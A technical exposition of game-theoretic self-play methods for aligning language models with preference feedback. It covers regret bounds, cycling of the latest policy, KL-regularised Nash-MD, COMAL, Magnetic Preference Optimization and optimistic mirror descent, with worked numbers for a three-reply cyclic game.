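The proof follows Freund and Schapire, who published a first version in 1996 and a fuller one in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the 1999 theorem to language models by using the model's current version as the opponent.

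Start with the logarithm of the update, for any reply y that has positive probability under π_1:

log π_{t+1}(y) − log π_t(y) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

Add up these equations for t = 1 to T. On the left, every version between the first and the last cancels, so

log π_{T+1}(y) − log π_1(y) = η Σ P(y ≻ π_t) − Σ log Z_t.

A probability can't exceed one, so log π_{T+1}(y) is at most zero. Therefore

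η Σ P(y ≻ π_t) ≤ log(1/π_1(y)) + Σ log Z_t.

The next step is to bound Z_t. Draw a reply from π_t and let X be its win rate against π_t. Then X lies between 0 and 1, its mean is one half because a policy ties with itself, and log Z_t is the logarithm of the mean of exp(ηX). Consider this quantity as a function of η. At η = 0 its value is zero and its slope is the mean of X, which is one half. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted version of π_t. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, however it is distributed, so

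log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8.

(In the worked step, log Z_1 is 0.505 and the bound is 0.625.) Put this into the previous inequality and divide by ηT. The average of P(y ≻ π_t) over the rounds is P(y ≻ π̄_T), so

P(y ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π_1(y)) / (ηT) + η/8.

The first term falls as η grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 log(1/π_1(y)) / T), which gives

P(y ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2 ≤ √( log(1/π_1(y)) / (2T) ).

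The proof assumes only that the game is symmetric and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the judge's preferences don't have to be consistent or fit a Bradley-Terry model.

### How good is the bound?

The guarantee covers every reply if it is calculated for the one with the lowest starting probability. In the example this is a, with probability 0.2, and log(1/0.2) is 1.61. About 80 rounds with η = 0.4 then guarantee that the average policy's exploitability is at most 0.1. Guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 8,000 rounds with η = 0.04, since ten times the accuracy always takes a hundred times as many rounds. With η fixed at 1, the guarantee never gets below 1/8, however long the policy trains, which is hardly better than the starting policy's exploitability of 0.14. These are worst-case figures, and an actual run may do better.

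The starting policy π_1 affects the bound only through log(1/π_1(y)), so making a reply y a million times less likely adds just 13.8 to this term. This makes the method conceivable for language models, although the term still grows with the reply's length. If π_1 gives a reply zero probability, the update can never introduce it and the bound is infinite.

The bound also covers opponents that mix replies. Averaging the summed equation over replies drawn from an opponent π replaces log(1/π_1(y)) with KL(π ‖ π_1), the form that Wu and colleagues quote from the 1999 paper. So the closer an opponent is to the starting model, the sooner the average policy is guaranteed to do at least roughly as well as that opponent.

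Published versions of the bound differ mainly in their constants. For n replies and a uniform start, Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper has √(2 log n / T) + log n / T, slightly more than twice the bound above, because they estimate the normaliser more crudely. Wu and colleagues set η = L/√T, where L is the largest value of log(1/π_1(y)). Their bound keeps the 1/√T rate but grows in proportion to L instead of √L, which makes it looser when L is large.

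Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove a similar result for a game in which each player also pays a penalty of τ KL(π ‖ μ) for leaving the reference model. They bound the average policy's duality gap in that game by a constant times

max(Bτ, 1) · √(D/T),

where D is the largest KL divergence of any allowed policy from π_1. The extra quantity B is an assumed limit on |log(π(y)/μ(y))|. They need it because the penalty's contribution to the update contains this logarithm, which, unlike a win rate, has no natural upper limit.

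Convergence can be faster in easy games. Swamy and colleagues consider games where one option beats every other by a majority margin above Δ and no margin between the remaining options exceeds Δ. With n options, the average policy's gap then shrinks like n/(ΔT), ignoring logarithmic factors. But this improves on the 1/√T bound only once T exceeds roughly n², so we can conclude little from it about a model with an enormous number of possible replies.

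### Why averaging works

The proof doesn't show that the latest version π_T approaches the equilibrium, and in this game it actually spirals away. It may seem strange that an average of policies that never settle should do better than any of them. The summed equation explains why. Write it out for two replies y and y′ and subtract one from the other. The normalisers cancel, and

P(y ≻ π̄_T) − P(y′ ≻ π̄_T) = (1/(ηT)) · ( log[π_{T+1}(y)/π_{T+1}(y′)] − log[π_1(y)/π_1(y′)] ).

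If the policy returns exactly to its starting point after T rounds, the right-hand side is zero, so all replies have the same win rate against the average policy. Since the average policy ties with itself, that win rate must be one half, which makes the average policy an exact equilibrium. If the policy returns only approximately, the error is small and is divided by ηT. Every reply that does well gains probability, which helps the replies that beat it, and these advantages cancel over a full loop.

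### Other opponents and bigger steps

Several other schemes also train a policy against its own past or present versions, and it is easy to confuse them. They differ in the opponent they use and in how far the policy moves in response:

| Scheme | Opponent in round t | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy best response | The latest version, π_t | The single reply that does best against the opponent |
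| Fictitious play | The average of all versions so far, π̄_t | The single reply that does best against the opponent |
| Self-play with multiplicative weights | The latest version, π_t | A limited step from π_t |
| Freund and Schapire's 1996 method | The policy that does best against π_t | A limited step from π_t |
| Nash-MD | A blend of π_t and the reference model | A limited step from the blend |
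| Nash-EMA | A model whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters | A gradient step from π_t |

The greedy scheme fails in the three-reply game because the policy cycles. The best response to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is c, the best response to c is a, the best response to a is b, and the best response to b is c again. Exploitability never falls below 0.3 during this cycle, but each new version beats the one before it 80% or 90% of the time, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would think training was going well. Averaging the policies doesn't fully fix this. The average approaches (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) instead of the equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), and c still beats that average 53.3% of the time.

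Liu and colleagues saw this behaviour when they ran DPO repeatedly on the game, collecting new comparisons from the latest policy each time. The policy jumped between extremes, such as giving reply a almost every time. Their explanation is that every reply in a cycle is beaten by another, so when a round of DPO ends close to a single reply, the next batch of comparisons favours one that beats it.

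*Fictitious play* also switches fully to a best response, but against the average of all earlier versions. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average policy converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. From the same start, fictitious play chooses c once, a twice, b three times and then c six times. The runs grow because each new version changes the average less than the one before. After these 13 versions, counting the starting policy, the average has an exploitability of 0.061. For a language model, every round would require a complete training run against replies from all the earlier models. Munos and colleagues point out that storing that many models and generating text from them takes a lot of memory and compute.

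Multiplicative weights turns out to be a softened form of fictitious play. Applying the update T times gives

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp(ηT · P(y ≻ π̄_T)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Although the policy meets only its latest version in each round, the result depends on how each reply does against the average of all of them. Fictitious play would put all the probability on the reply with the highest win rate against that average, whereas multiplicative weights tilts the starting policy toward the replies with high win rates. The learner doesn't have to keep the old models to do this, because the current probabilities already reflect every earlier round. It needs them only if it wants to answer with the average policy at the end.

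In Freund and Schapire's method in the table, the learner plays against the strongest possible opponent in each round. The averages of both players' policies approach an equilibrium, and Freund and Schapire used this result to give a short new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. The method would be impractical for training language models because finding the strongest opponent requires its own training run.

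Munos and colleagues designed the last two schemes. The blend in Nash-MD has probabilities proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ), so a larger penalty weight τ brings the opponent closer to the reference model. Nash-EMA is based on fictitious play but averages network parameters instead of probabilities. This requires only one extra model, but the averaged model only approximates a mixture of the past versions.

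Swamy and colleagues also depart from pure self-play in their experiments on simulated control tasks, such as walking robots. They score each new attempt by its win rate against a queue of the last 10 to 100 attempts, so the opponent is a mixture of recent versions of the policy. The queue avoids generating new opponents for every update, but it doesn't carry over to chat models, where the two replies being compared must answer the same prompt.

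## Why does the latest version circle the equilibrium, and what does a penalty change?

Self-play with multiplicative weights makes the average policy hard to beat, but developers normally deploy the latest version, π_T. Low exploitability for the average implies little about π_T. In games like the three-reply example, where the equilibrium uses every reply, each update moves the policy further from the equilibrium.

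### Every update moves outward

Game theorists call an equilibrium *fully mixed* if it gives every reply positive probability. Let π* be such an equilibrium, and measure the policy's distance from it by KL(π* ‖ π_t). One update adds η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t to the log-probability of each reply y. Averaging over replies drawn from π* gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t).

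Every reply scores one half against a fully mixed π*, so π_t does too. The change in distance is therefore log Z_t − η/2.

Z_t is the mean of exp(ηX), where X, the win rate against π_t of a reply drawn from π_t, has mean one half. The exponential is convex, so Z_t is at least exp(η/2) by Jensen's inequality. The distance therefore never shrinks, whatever the step size. It stays the same only if all replies have the same win rate, which means π_t is already an equilibrium.

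In the worked step with η = 1, log Z_1 was 0.5046, so the KL divergence rose by 0.0046, from 0.122 to 0.127. Yet exploitability fell slightly in the same step. A policy can become harder to beat on part of its path even as the path spirals outward.

For small steps, the increase is about η²/2 times the variance of X. Halving η cuts the increase per update to a quarter, but the policy then needs twice as many updates to complete a lap around the equilibrium, so the increase per lap only halves. Close to the equilibrium of the three-reply game, a lap takes about 30/η updates and multiplies the KL divergence by about e^(1.3η). The divergence therefore grows by about 48% per lap at η = 0.3 and 4% at η = 0.03.

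In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift vanishes and the policy follows the same loop forever. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a general version for two players who learn in continuous time. If the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, from almost every starting point. This holds for a family of no-regret rules, including the continuous forms of multiplicative weights and projected gradient ascent, and the two players may use different rules. Their regret still shrinks at the fastest possible rate, so low regret doesn't show whether the players are settling down.

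Real updates have a finite size. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) shows that with any constant step size, play converges to the boundary, where some replies have almost no probability, instead of returning to its start. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows the same movement away from equilibrium with decreasing step sizes and with other rules, such as gradient descent. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), a randomised version of the update also reaches the boundary, while its time average approaches an equilibrium. Near a corner of the boundary, a policy gives almost the same reply every time, which makes it easy to exploit.

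Liu and colleagues ran several training methods on this game to see where the latest version goes. With exact win rates, multiplicative weights moved away from the equilibrium. When the methods had only sampled comparisons, with η = 0.3, repeated IPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry judge, reproduced the multiplicative weights path up to sampling error. SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, cycled in much the same way.

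Circling is a problem only for prompts whose best replies form a cycle (or tie). If one reply beats all the others, π* always gives that reply, and P(π* ≻ π_t) is above one half whenever π_t sometimes gives another. For small enough steps, the term −η P(π* ≻ π_t) then outweighs log Z_t, so the latest version converges. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when the equilibrium uses only some of the replies, the policy first drops those that no equilibrium uses and then keeps moving among the rest.

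### Why not deploy the average?

Answering with the average policy means keeping every version of the model, because any of them may have to answer the next prompt. Eighty versions of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Liu and colleagues point out that all the models would have to be running at once, and they know of nobody who has done this.

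A developer could instead choose one version at random after training and deploy only that one. Averaged over the random choice, it does as well against a fixed opponent as the average policy does. But an opponent who can test the deployed model can find its particular weakness, and each version has a large weakness if the versions have been circling.

Averaging the networks' parameters takes little compute, but the resulting policy differs from the average policy. Suppose a network has one parameter θ and gives reply a with probability σ(θ) and reply b otherwise. A version with θ = −2 gives reply a 12% of the time, and a version with θ = 6 gives reply a almost always, so the average policy gives reply a 56% of the time. A network with the average parameter, θ = 2, gives reply a 88% of the time.

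Munos and colleagues use parameter averaging anyway in Nash-EMA, where the opponent's parameters follow a moving average:

θ̄_t = (1 − β) θ_t + β θ̄_{t−1}.

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary self-play, and β = 1 gives a fixed opponent, the starting model. The paper tests values such as 0.999, which spreads the average over roughly the last thousand updates. It offers no proof that this approximates a mixture of past policies well, but cites earlier work in deep learning as support. In its summarisation test, the averaged model beat the latest one 66% of the time with β = 0.9995, but only 48% with β = 0.999.

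### The regularised game

A different approach is to change the game so that the latest version can settle. Munos and colleagues charge each player for leaving the reference model μ:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

The payoffs still sum to one, and the game is still symmetric. This *regularised game* has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the original game may have several. Against a fixed opponent π′, the win rate is linear in π and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so there is only one best response to π′. If π and π′ were both equilibrium policies, both would be best responses to π′, because equilibrium policies in a constant-sum game are interchangeable. Therefore π = π′.

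Call this equilibrium π*_τ. It is the best response to itself, which has the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

π*_τ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*_τ)/τ).

In this formula, a reply's reward is its win rate against the policy itself. The formula describes the equilibrium but doesn't give a way to compute it, because π*_τ appears on both sides.

### From mirror descent to Nash-MD

The most direct way to find π*_τ is to run mirror descent on the new payoff. The penalty subtracts τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y)) from each reply's win rate in the multiplicative weights formula, so a reply loses credit if the policy already gives it more often than the reference model does. The update becomes

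π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The first two factors, once normalised, are Nash-MD's geometric blend of the current policy and the reference model. Call it ν_t. Plain mirror descent starts from ν_t but rewards replies that beat π_t, whereas Nash-MD also uses the blend as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ν_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ ν_t)).

For example, take the three-reply game with reference model (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), η = 1 and τ = 0.5, and suppose the policy has reached the original equilibrium, about (0.364, 0.273, 0.364). Since ητ is one half, each entry of the blend is proportional to the square root of the product of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, which gives ν_t = (0.278, 0.381, 0.341). The win rates against this blend are 0.450 for a, 0.475 for b and 0.569 for c. Multiplying the blend by the exponentials of these win rates and normalising gives the next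 policy, (0.264, 0.371, 0.365). In the regularised game, the policy therefore moves from the original equilibrium back toward the reference model.

The convergence proof repeats the calculation that showed the outward drift, with ν_t in place of π_t. Taking logarithms in the definition of the blend shows that, for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ ν_t) = (1 − ητ) KL(π ‖ π_t) + ητ KL(π ‖ μ) + log C_t,

where C_t is the normaliser of the blend. Setting π = ν_t makes the left side zero, so log C_t is at most −ητ KL(ν_t ‖ μ). Next comes the multiplicative step. Since ν_t ties with itself, the logarithm of that step's normaliser is at most η/2 + η²/8, as in the proof for the average policy. Putting the pieces together for π = π*_τ gives

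KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + η [1/2 − P_τ(π*_τ ≻ ν_t)] + η²/8.

The bracket can't be positive, because the equilibrium of the regularised game scores at least one half in that game against every opponent. The leftover penalty terms add up to a payoff of the same game because the opponent is ν_t. Each step therefore removes a share ητ of the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium and adds at most η²/8. With a fixed step size, the policy ends up within about η/(8τ) of the equilibrium in KL divergence. Shrinking the steps over time removes the remaining distance.

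Munos and colleagues use a more general estimate for the drift, 2η² instead of η²/8. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), they obtain

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The same argument with η²/8 gives 1/(2τ²(T + 1)), which is sixteen times smaller. Both bounds apply to the latest version, and the algorithm needs only the current policy and the reference model.

Drawing a reply from the blend is hard because C_t is a sum over all possible replies. Munos and colleagues therefore blend the two models' next-token probabilities at each step of writing, which can give a different distribution over replies. Suppose both models begin with token A or B with equal probability. After B they agree on the rest of the reply. After A there are two possible continuations, and one model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. An equal geometric blend of whole replies starts with A only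 37.5% of the time, because it gives more weight to replies on which the models agree. Blending token by token starts with A half the time. The convergence proof covers only the blend of whole replies, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference for future work.

### Does the opponent have to be a blend?

Nash-MD's guarantee might suggest that plain mirror descent would keep circling in the regularised game. Liu and colleagues prove that it doesn't, provided that the steps are small enough. If η ≤ τ/(τ² + 0.5), then after k updates from the reference model

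KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^k KL(π*_τ ‖ μ).

In their proof, the penalty again removes a share ητ of the distance with each update. Each update also introduces an error, because it responds to the opponent's current policy while the opponent is changing too. The limit on η ensures that this error cancels at most about half of the reduction. Convergence in which the distance shrinks by a constant factor with each update is called *linear*, and it eventually gives a smaller bound than any that falls like 1/T.

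In the three-reply game with τ = 0.5, the largest allowed step is η = 2/3, so the distance to π*_τ falls by at least a sixth with each update. Starting from the reference model, which is only 0.017 from π*_τ in KL divergence, ten updates bring the distance below 0.003. Nash-MD's published bound, 32/(T + 1), doesn't drop below the starting distance until about 1,860 updates.

The main theoretical advantage of Nash-MD's blended opponent over plain mirror descent is that it allows larger steps. Munos and colleagues mention another advantage, that the rate in Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on the smallest probability the reference model gives to any reply, which is tiny for a language model. The speed of plain mirror descent does depend on that probability in an analysis by Shani and colleagues (2024), but Liu and colleagues prove a rate for it that doesn't.

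Both methods slow down when the penalty is weak. For small τ, the step-size limit for plain mirror descent is about 2τ, and each update removes a fraction of about τ² of the distance. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for their experiments, the bound for plain mirror descent takes 10,800 updates to halve. For Nash-MD, the bound after 10,000 updates is 12.5, or 0.78 with the smaller constant. A KL divergence of k can change a win rate by as much as √(k/2), so even a bound of 0.78 is too loose to rule anything out. These theorems explain why the latest version should settle eventually, but not why a short run would give good results.

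The step limit is probably stricter than necessary. Liu and colleagues simulated INPO, Zhang and colleagues' method, which runs plain mirror descent in the regularised game. They used η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1. The policy converged even though the theorem allows η to be at most 0.196 for this τ, but it converged to the regularised equilibrium, not to (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

### The price of settling

An opponent in the real world doesn't pay a KL penalty, so what matters is how π*_τ does in the original game. Taking logarithms in the formula for π*_τ and averaging to remove the normaliser gives an exact answer for every reply:

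P(y ≻ π*_τ) − 1/2 = τ [ log(π*_τ(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) ].

The replies that beat the policy are the ones whose probability it has raised the most, and the penalty has stopped it from raising them further. For the reference model (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), solving the equilibrium equations numerically gives:

| Penalty weight τ | Regularised equilibrium (a, b, c) | Best reply against it | That reply's win rate |
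|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.18, 0.43, 0.39) | c | 61.8% |
| 0.1 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | c | 52.9% |
| 0.01 | (0.36, 0.27, 0.37) | a | 50.5% |

With τ = 0.5, training has gained very little, since c already won 64% of the time against the reference model. With τ = 0.1, the policy is close to unbeatable. Liu and colleagues object to regularised methods because with any positive τ, the policy is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time. In this game, though, a small penalty lowers the guaranteed win rate only slightly below half.

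The penalty can do much more harm if the reference model rarely gives the best reply. Suppose one reply beats each of the others 90% of the time, the others all tie with each other, and the reference model gives the best reply once in a million tries. The best reply's win rate against any policy is 0.4 higher than that of the others, so at the regularised equilibrium its odds are e^(0.4/τ) times its odds under μ. With τ = 0.1 that factor is about 55, so the policy still almost never gives the best reply and loses to it 90% of the time. With τ = 0.02 the factor is about 485 million, and the policy gives the best reply 99.8% of the time. This game has no cycle, so multiplicative weights would reach the best reply without any penalty.

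Why accept a penalty, then? Averaging the exact formula over an opponent's replies shows that any opponent π satisfies

P(π ≻ π*_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ [ KL(π ‖ μ) − KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) ].

An opponent must therefore move far from the reference model to win often. The reference model has a KL divergence of zero, so it wins less than half the time against π*_τ, unless the two are identical. With τ = 0.008, an opponent whose KL divergence from μ is 10 can win at most 58% of the time. The bound is useless for an opponent that always gives the same long reply, because that opponent's KL divergence can easily exceed 100.

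Munos and colleagues give two reasons for staying close to μ. A learned preference model, like a reward model, may be less accurate on unfamiliar replies, and developers may already know that the reference model is safe. An opponent far from μ may win often because of this judge's mistakes, not because its replies are better. The original equilibrium is also unbeatable only according to that judge. The penalty is easiest to defend when developers distrust the judge on unfamiliar replies. If the judge is accurate everywhere, the penalty makes the policy easier to beat, and its remaining benefit is that the latest version settles.

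### Does it have to be this penalty?

Nash-MD depends on KL(π ‖ μ), often called *reverse KL*, because that penalty produces the geometric blend. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by keeping the current policy as the opponent and adding the penalty to the training loss as a separate term. Developers can then use another measure of distance without changing how they sample replies. Besides reverse KL, the paper tests *forward KL*, which is KL(μ ‖ π); a chi-squared distance; and a combination of forward and reverse KL.

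The latest version provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with the chosen penalty if η ≤ τ and the penalty curves at least as strongly as the regulariser that defines the mirror step. For multiplicative weights, that regulariser is the negative entropy, whose curvature in the direction of reply y is 1/π(y). Reverse KL has the same curvature, so the theorem covers it. Forward KL has curvature μ(y)/π(y)², which is too small for replies that the policy π gives more often than the reference model μ does, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why a stronger forward KL penalty lowered win rates in their experiments.

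That explanation is doubtful, because the usual chi-squared penalty, the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y), fails the same condition but still did slightly better than no penalty. Its curvature, 2/μ(y), is too small for replies that the policy has almost dropped. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of a fixed opponent. On it, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5% with SPPO (which has no penalty), 30.0% with chi-squared, 34.2% with reverse KL and 35.4% with the combination. Reverse KL also produced the most varied replies.

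When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, the third round produced the best version. They hypothesise that the model later declined because it learned to exploit a small, inaccurate judge. Benchmark scores can't distinguish this from circling, since a policy circling an equilibrium would also improve for a while and then get worse. The comparison also somewhat favours the penalised models, because Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty's type and weight but ran SPPO with its default settings.

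## Which methods bring the latest version to the original equilibrium?

A multiplicative weights update raises the replies that beat π_t, but those win rates are out of date as soon as the policy has moved. In a cyclic game, this lag pushes the policy outward. Suppose the update could instead use the win rates against the policy it is about to produce:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1})).

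This *implicit* update never moves the policy away from an equilibrium, whatever the step size. It is hard to compute because π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the equation. Researchers have tried solving the equation with an inner training loop, estimating the new win rates from past ones, and taking a trial step to measure them.

### Moving the reference model

When η = 1/τ, the implicit update is the same as the formula for the equilibrium of the regularised game whose reference model is π_t. A developer can therefore solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference model, and repeat. Liu and colleagues call this method COMAL and trace it to Arkadi Nemirovski's 2004 "conceptual prox method". A related method helped train an AI system for the board game Stratego.

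Let μ_1 be the starting model and μ_{k+1} the equilibrium of the game regularised toward μ_k. Then

log μ_{k+1}(y) − log μ_k(y) = P(y ≻ μ_{k+1})/τ − log Z_k.

Average this once over replies drawn from an original equilibrium π*, and once over replies drawn from μ_{k+1}, which scores one half against itself. Subtracting one result from the other removes Z_k and leaves

KL(π* ‖ μ_{k+1}) = KL(π* ‖ μ_k) − KL(μ_{k+1} ‖ μ_k) − [P(π* ≻ μ_{k+1}) − 1/2]/τ.

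The KL divergence in the middle can't be negative. The bracket can't be negative either, because no policy beats π* more than half the time. The distance to π* therefore never rises. This holds for any positive τ, so the penalty doesn't have to shrink during training.

In the three-reply game with τ = 0.1, solving the equations numerically gives:

| Reference model | Probabilities (a, b, c) | KL divergence from π* | Best reply's win rate |
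|---|---|---|---|
| μ_1 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.122 | 64.0% (c) |
| μ_2 | (0.27, 0.28, 0.45) | 0.021 | 52.9% (c) |
| μ_3 | (0.36, 0.24, 0.40) | 0.004 | 52.5% (a) |
| μ_4 | (0.38, 0.26, 0.36) | 0.001 | 50.7% (b) |

An ordinary multiplicative weights step of the same size, η = 10, would go from μ_1 to about (0.04, 0.21, 0.75), which loses to *a* 64% of the time. A stronger penalty makes each move shorter. Near the equilibrium, a move with τ = 0.5 removes about 15% of the KL divergence, compared with about 80% for τ = 0.1. But the regularised game takes longer to solve when the penalty is weak.

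Liu and colleagues prove that the sequence of reference models converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they do not give a rate. They assume that some equilibrium has *full support*, meaning that it gives positive probability to every reply the starting model can produce. They use this assumption to show that no reply's probability shrinks to zero.

The theorem also allows approximate solutions, provided their error falls like 1/k⁴. The inner updates converge linearly, so the k-th game needs only about log k of them. But the constant is so strict that, in the three-reply game, the first regularised game must be solved to a KL accuracy of about 10⁻²⁴. In their simulation, Liu and colleagues ran only 25 inner updates for each of 200 reference models. With their settings, this leaves roughly a quarter of the KL distance to each regularised equilibrium, but the policy still converged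 to (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use the same outer loop but a slightly different inner update. The reference model acts as a "magnet", and each new policy maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

The solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [π_t(y) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

This is the plain mirror descent update for the regularised game, with the step size reduced from η to η/(1 + ητ). If η is small enough compared with τ, each update multiplies the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + ητ). This is the linear rate stated in the abstract, and it applies to each regularised game. For the original game, the paper proves that the sequence of regularised equilibria converges, but gives no rate. This result requires only that the first reference model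 give every reply positive probability.

To save memory, the practical version by Wang and colleagues keeps one extra model and uses it as both the reference model and the opponent, replacing it with the current policy after a fixed number of updates. The opponent therefore stays fixed between replacements. With exact updates, each of these phases amounts to a single multiplicative weights step from the old reference model, with a step size of at most 1/τ. In a game with a fully mixed equilibrium, such steps move away from the equilibrium, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover this version.

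### Extrapolating the win rates

*Optimistic multiplicative weights* needs no inner loop. Write g_t(y) for P(y ≻ π_t). If win rates keep changing at their present pace, the next ones will be g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}), so the update uses that estimate:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η [2g_t(y) − g_{t−1}(y)]).

There is no earlier win rate in the first round, so the first step is the ordinary one. In the three-reply game with η = 1, it moves the policy from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). Here is the second step:

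| | g_1 | g_2 | 2g_2 − g_1 | New probability | With the ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.390 | 0.412 | 0.434 | 0.167 | 0.162 |
| **b** | 0.460 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.438 | 0.445 |
| **c** | 0.640 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.392 |

Reply b still has a higher win rate than a in the latest round, but a's win rate is rising and b's is falling, so the extrapolation ranks a higher. The actual win rates against the new policy are 0.443 for a, 0.409 for b and 0.625 for the third reply. For a and b, the extrapolated estimate is much closer to these values than g_2 was.

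The KL divergence from π* starts at 0.127. The optimistic step lowers it to 0.123, while the ordinary step raises it to 0.132. Near the equilibrium, with η = 1, each update reduces the divergence by about 4.6% under the optimistic rule and increases it by about 4.4% under the ordinary rule.

### What optimism guarantees

Optimism also speeds up the average policy. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, quote a regret bound for the optimistic rule. For n replies and a uniform start, regret is at most

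(log n)/η + η Σ (largest change in any win rate)² − (1/(4η)) Σ (total change in the probabilities)²,

where both sums run over the rounds. In self-play, win rates change only because the policy does, and no win rate can change by more than half the total change in the probabilities. With η = 1/2, the negative sum therefore outweighs the positive one, and regret stays below 2 log n however long training lasts. The average policy's exploitability is then at most 2 log n / T. For three replies, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 220 rounds, compared with about 5,500 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

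Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), the group that developed INPO, brought this idea to language models in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. Their method, ONPO, takes two steps from an auxiliary policy π′_t in each round. The first uses the previous round's win rates to produce π_t, the policy that plays. The second uses the win rates observed against π_t to produce π′_{t+1}. Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives the update with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. ONPO has no reference-model penalty because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a penalty would add changes in log-probabilities to the regret bound, and the negative sum can't cancel them.

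The theorem bounds the average policy's duality gap by 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the start. The 1/T rate is right, but √D is too small when D is large, and the regret argument gives about 4D/T. Suppose one reply always wins and starts with probability e^(−100), the lowest of any reply, so that D = 100. With the theorem's step size of 1/2, each update raises that reply's log-odds by about a quarter on average. After 100 rounds the policy still almost never gives that reply, and the duality gap is close to 1, well above the stated bound of 0.4.

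ONPO's guarantee covers the average policy, but the algorithm returns the latest version. A later paper by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, partly fills this gap by proving that optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly in the original game after an initial phase. The proof assumes exact win rates, a full-support equilibrium, and a step size η below 1/(2L), where L is the largest margin by which any reply beats another. In the three-reply game, L is 0.4, so η must be below 1.25.

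If the game has many equilibria, the policy converges to the one closest to its starting point in KL divergence. From a uniform start, this is the most evenly spread equilibrium. The policy may oscillate at first while replies with tiny probabilities recover. The proof tracks this recovery, which is exponential.

After the initial phase, the KL divergence shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to η²ε³C², where ε is the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium and C measures how exploitable a policy must be for a given distance from equilibrium. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues required a unique equilibrium and had exp(−3 log(n)/ε) in place of ε³. If the equilibrium uses eleven replies equally often, the old factor is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵ and the new one is about 0.00075.

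This is a large improvement, but the result is still far from useful for a language model. A full-support equilibrium over a million replies has ε of at most one in a million, so ε³ is at most 10⁻¹⁸. The bound on the length of the initial phase contains 1/ε⁶. Convergence can be much faster than the bound, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the latest version under optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly in some zero-sum games. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ε and C depend on the game and can be arbitrarily small.

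### Taking a trial step

A developer can also measure the new win rates instead of extrapolating them. *Mirror-prox*, another of Nemirovski's methods, takes an ordinary multiplicative weights step to a trial policy π_{t+1/2}, collects comparisons against that policy, and then returns to π_t and takes the real step with the new win rates:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})).

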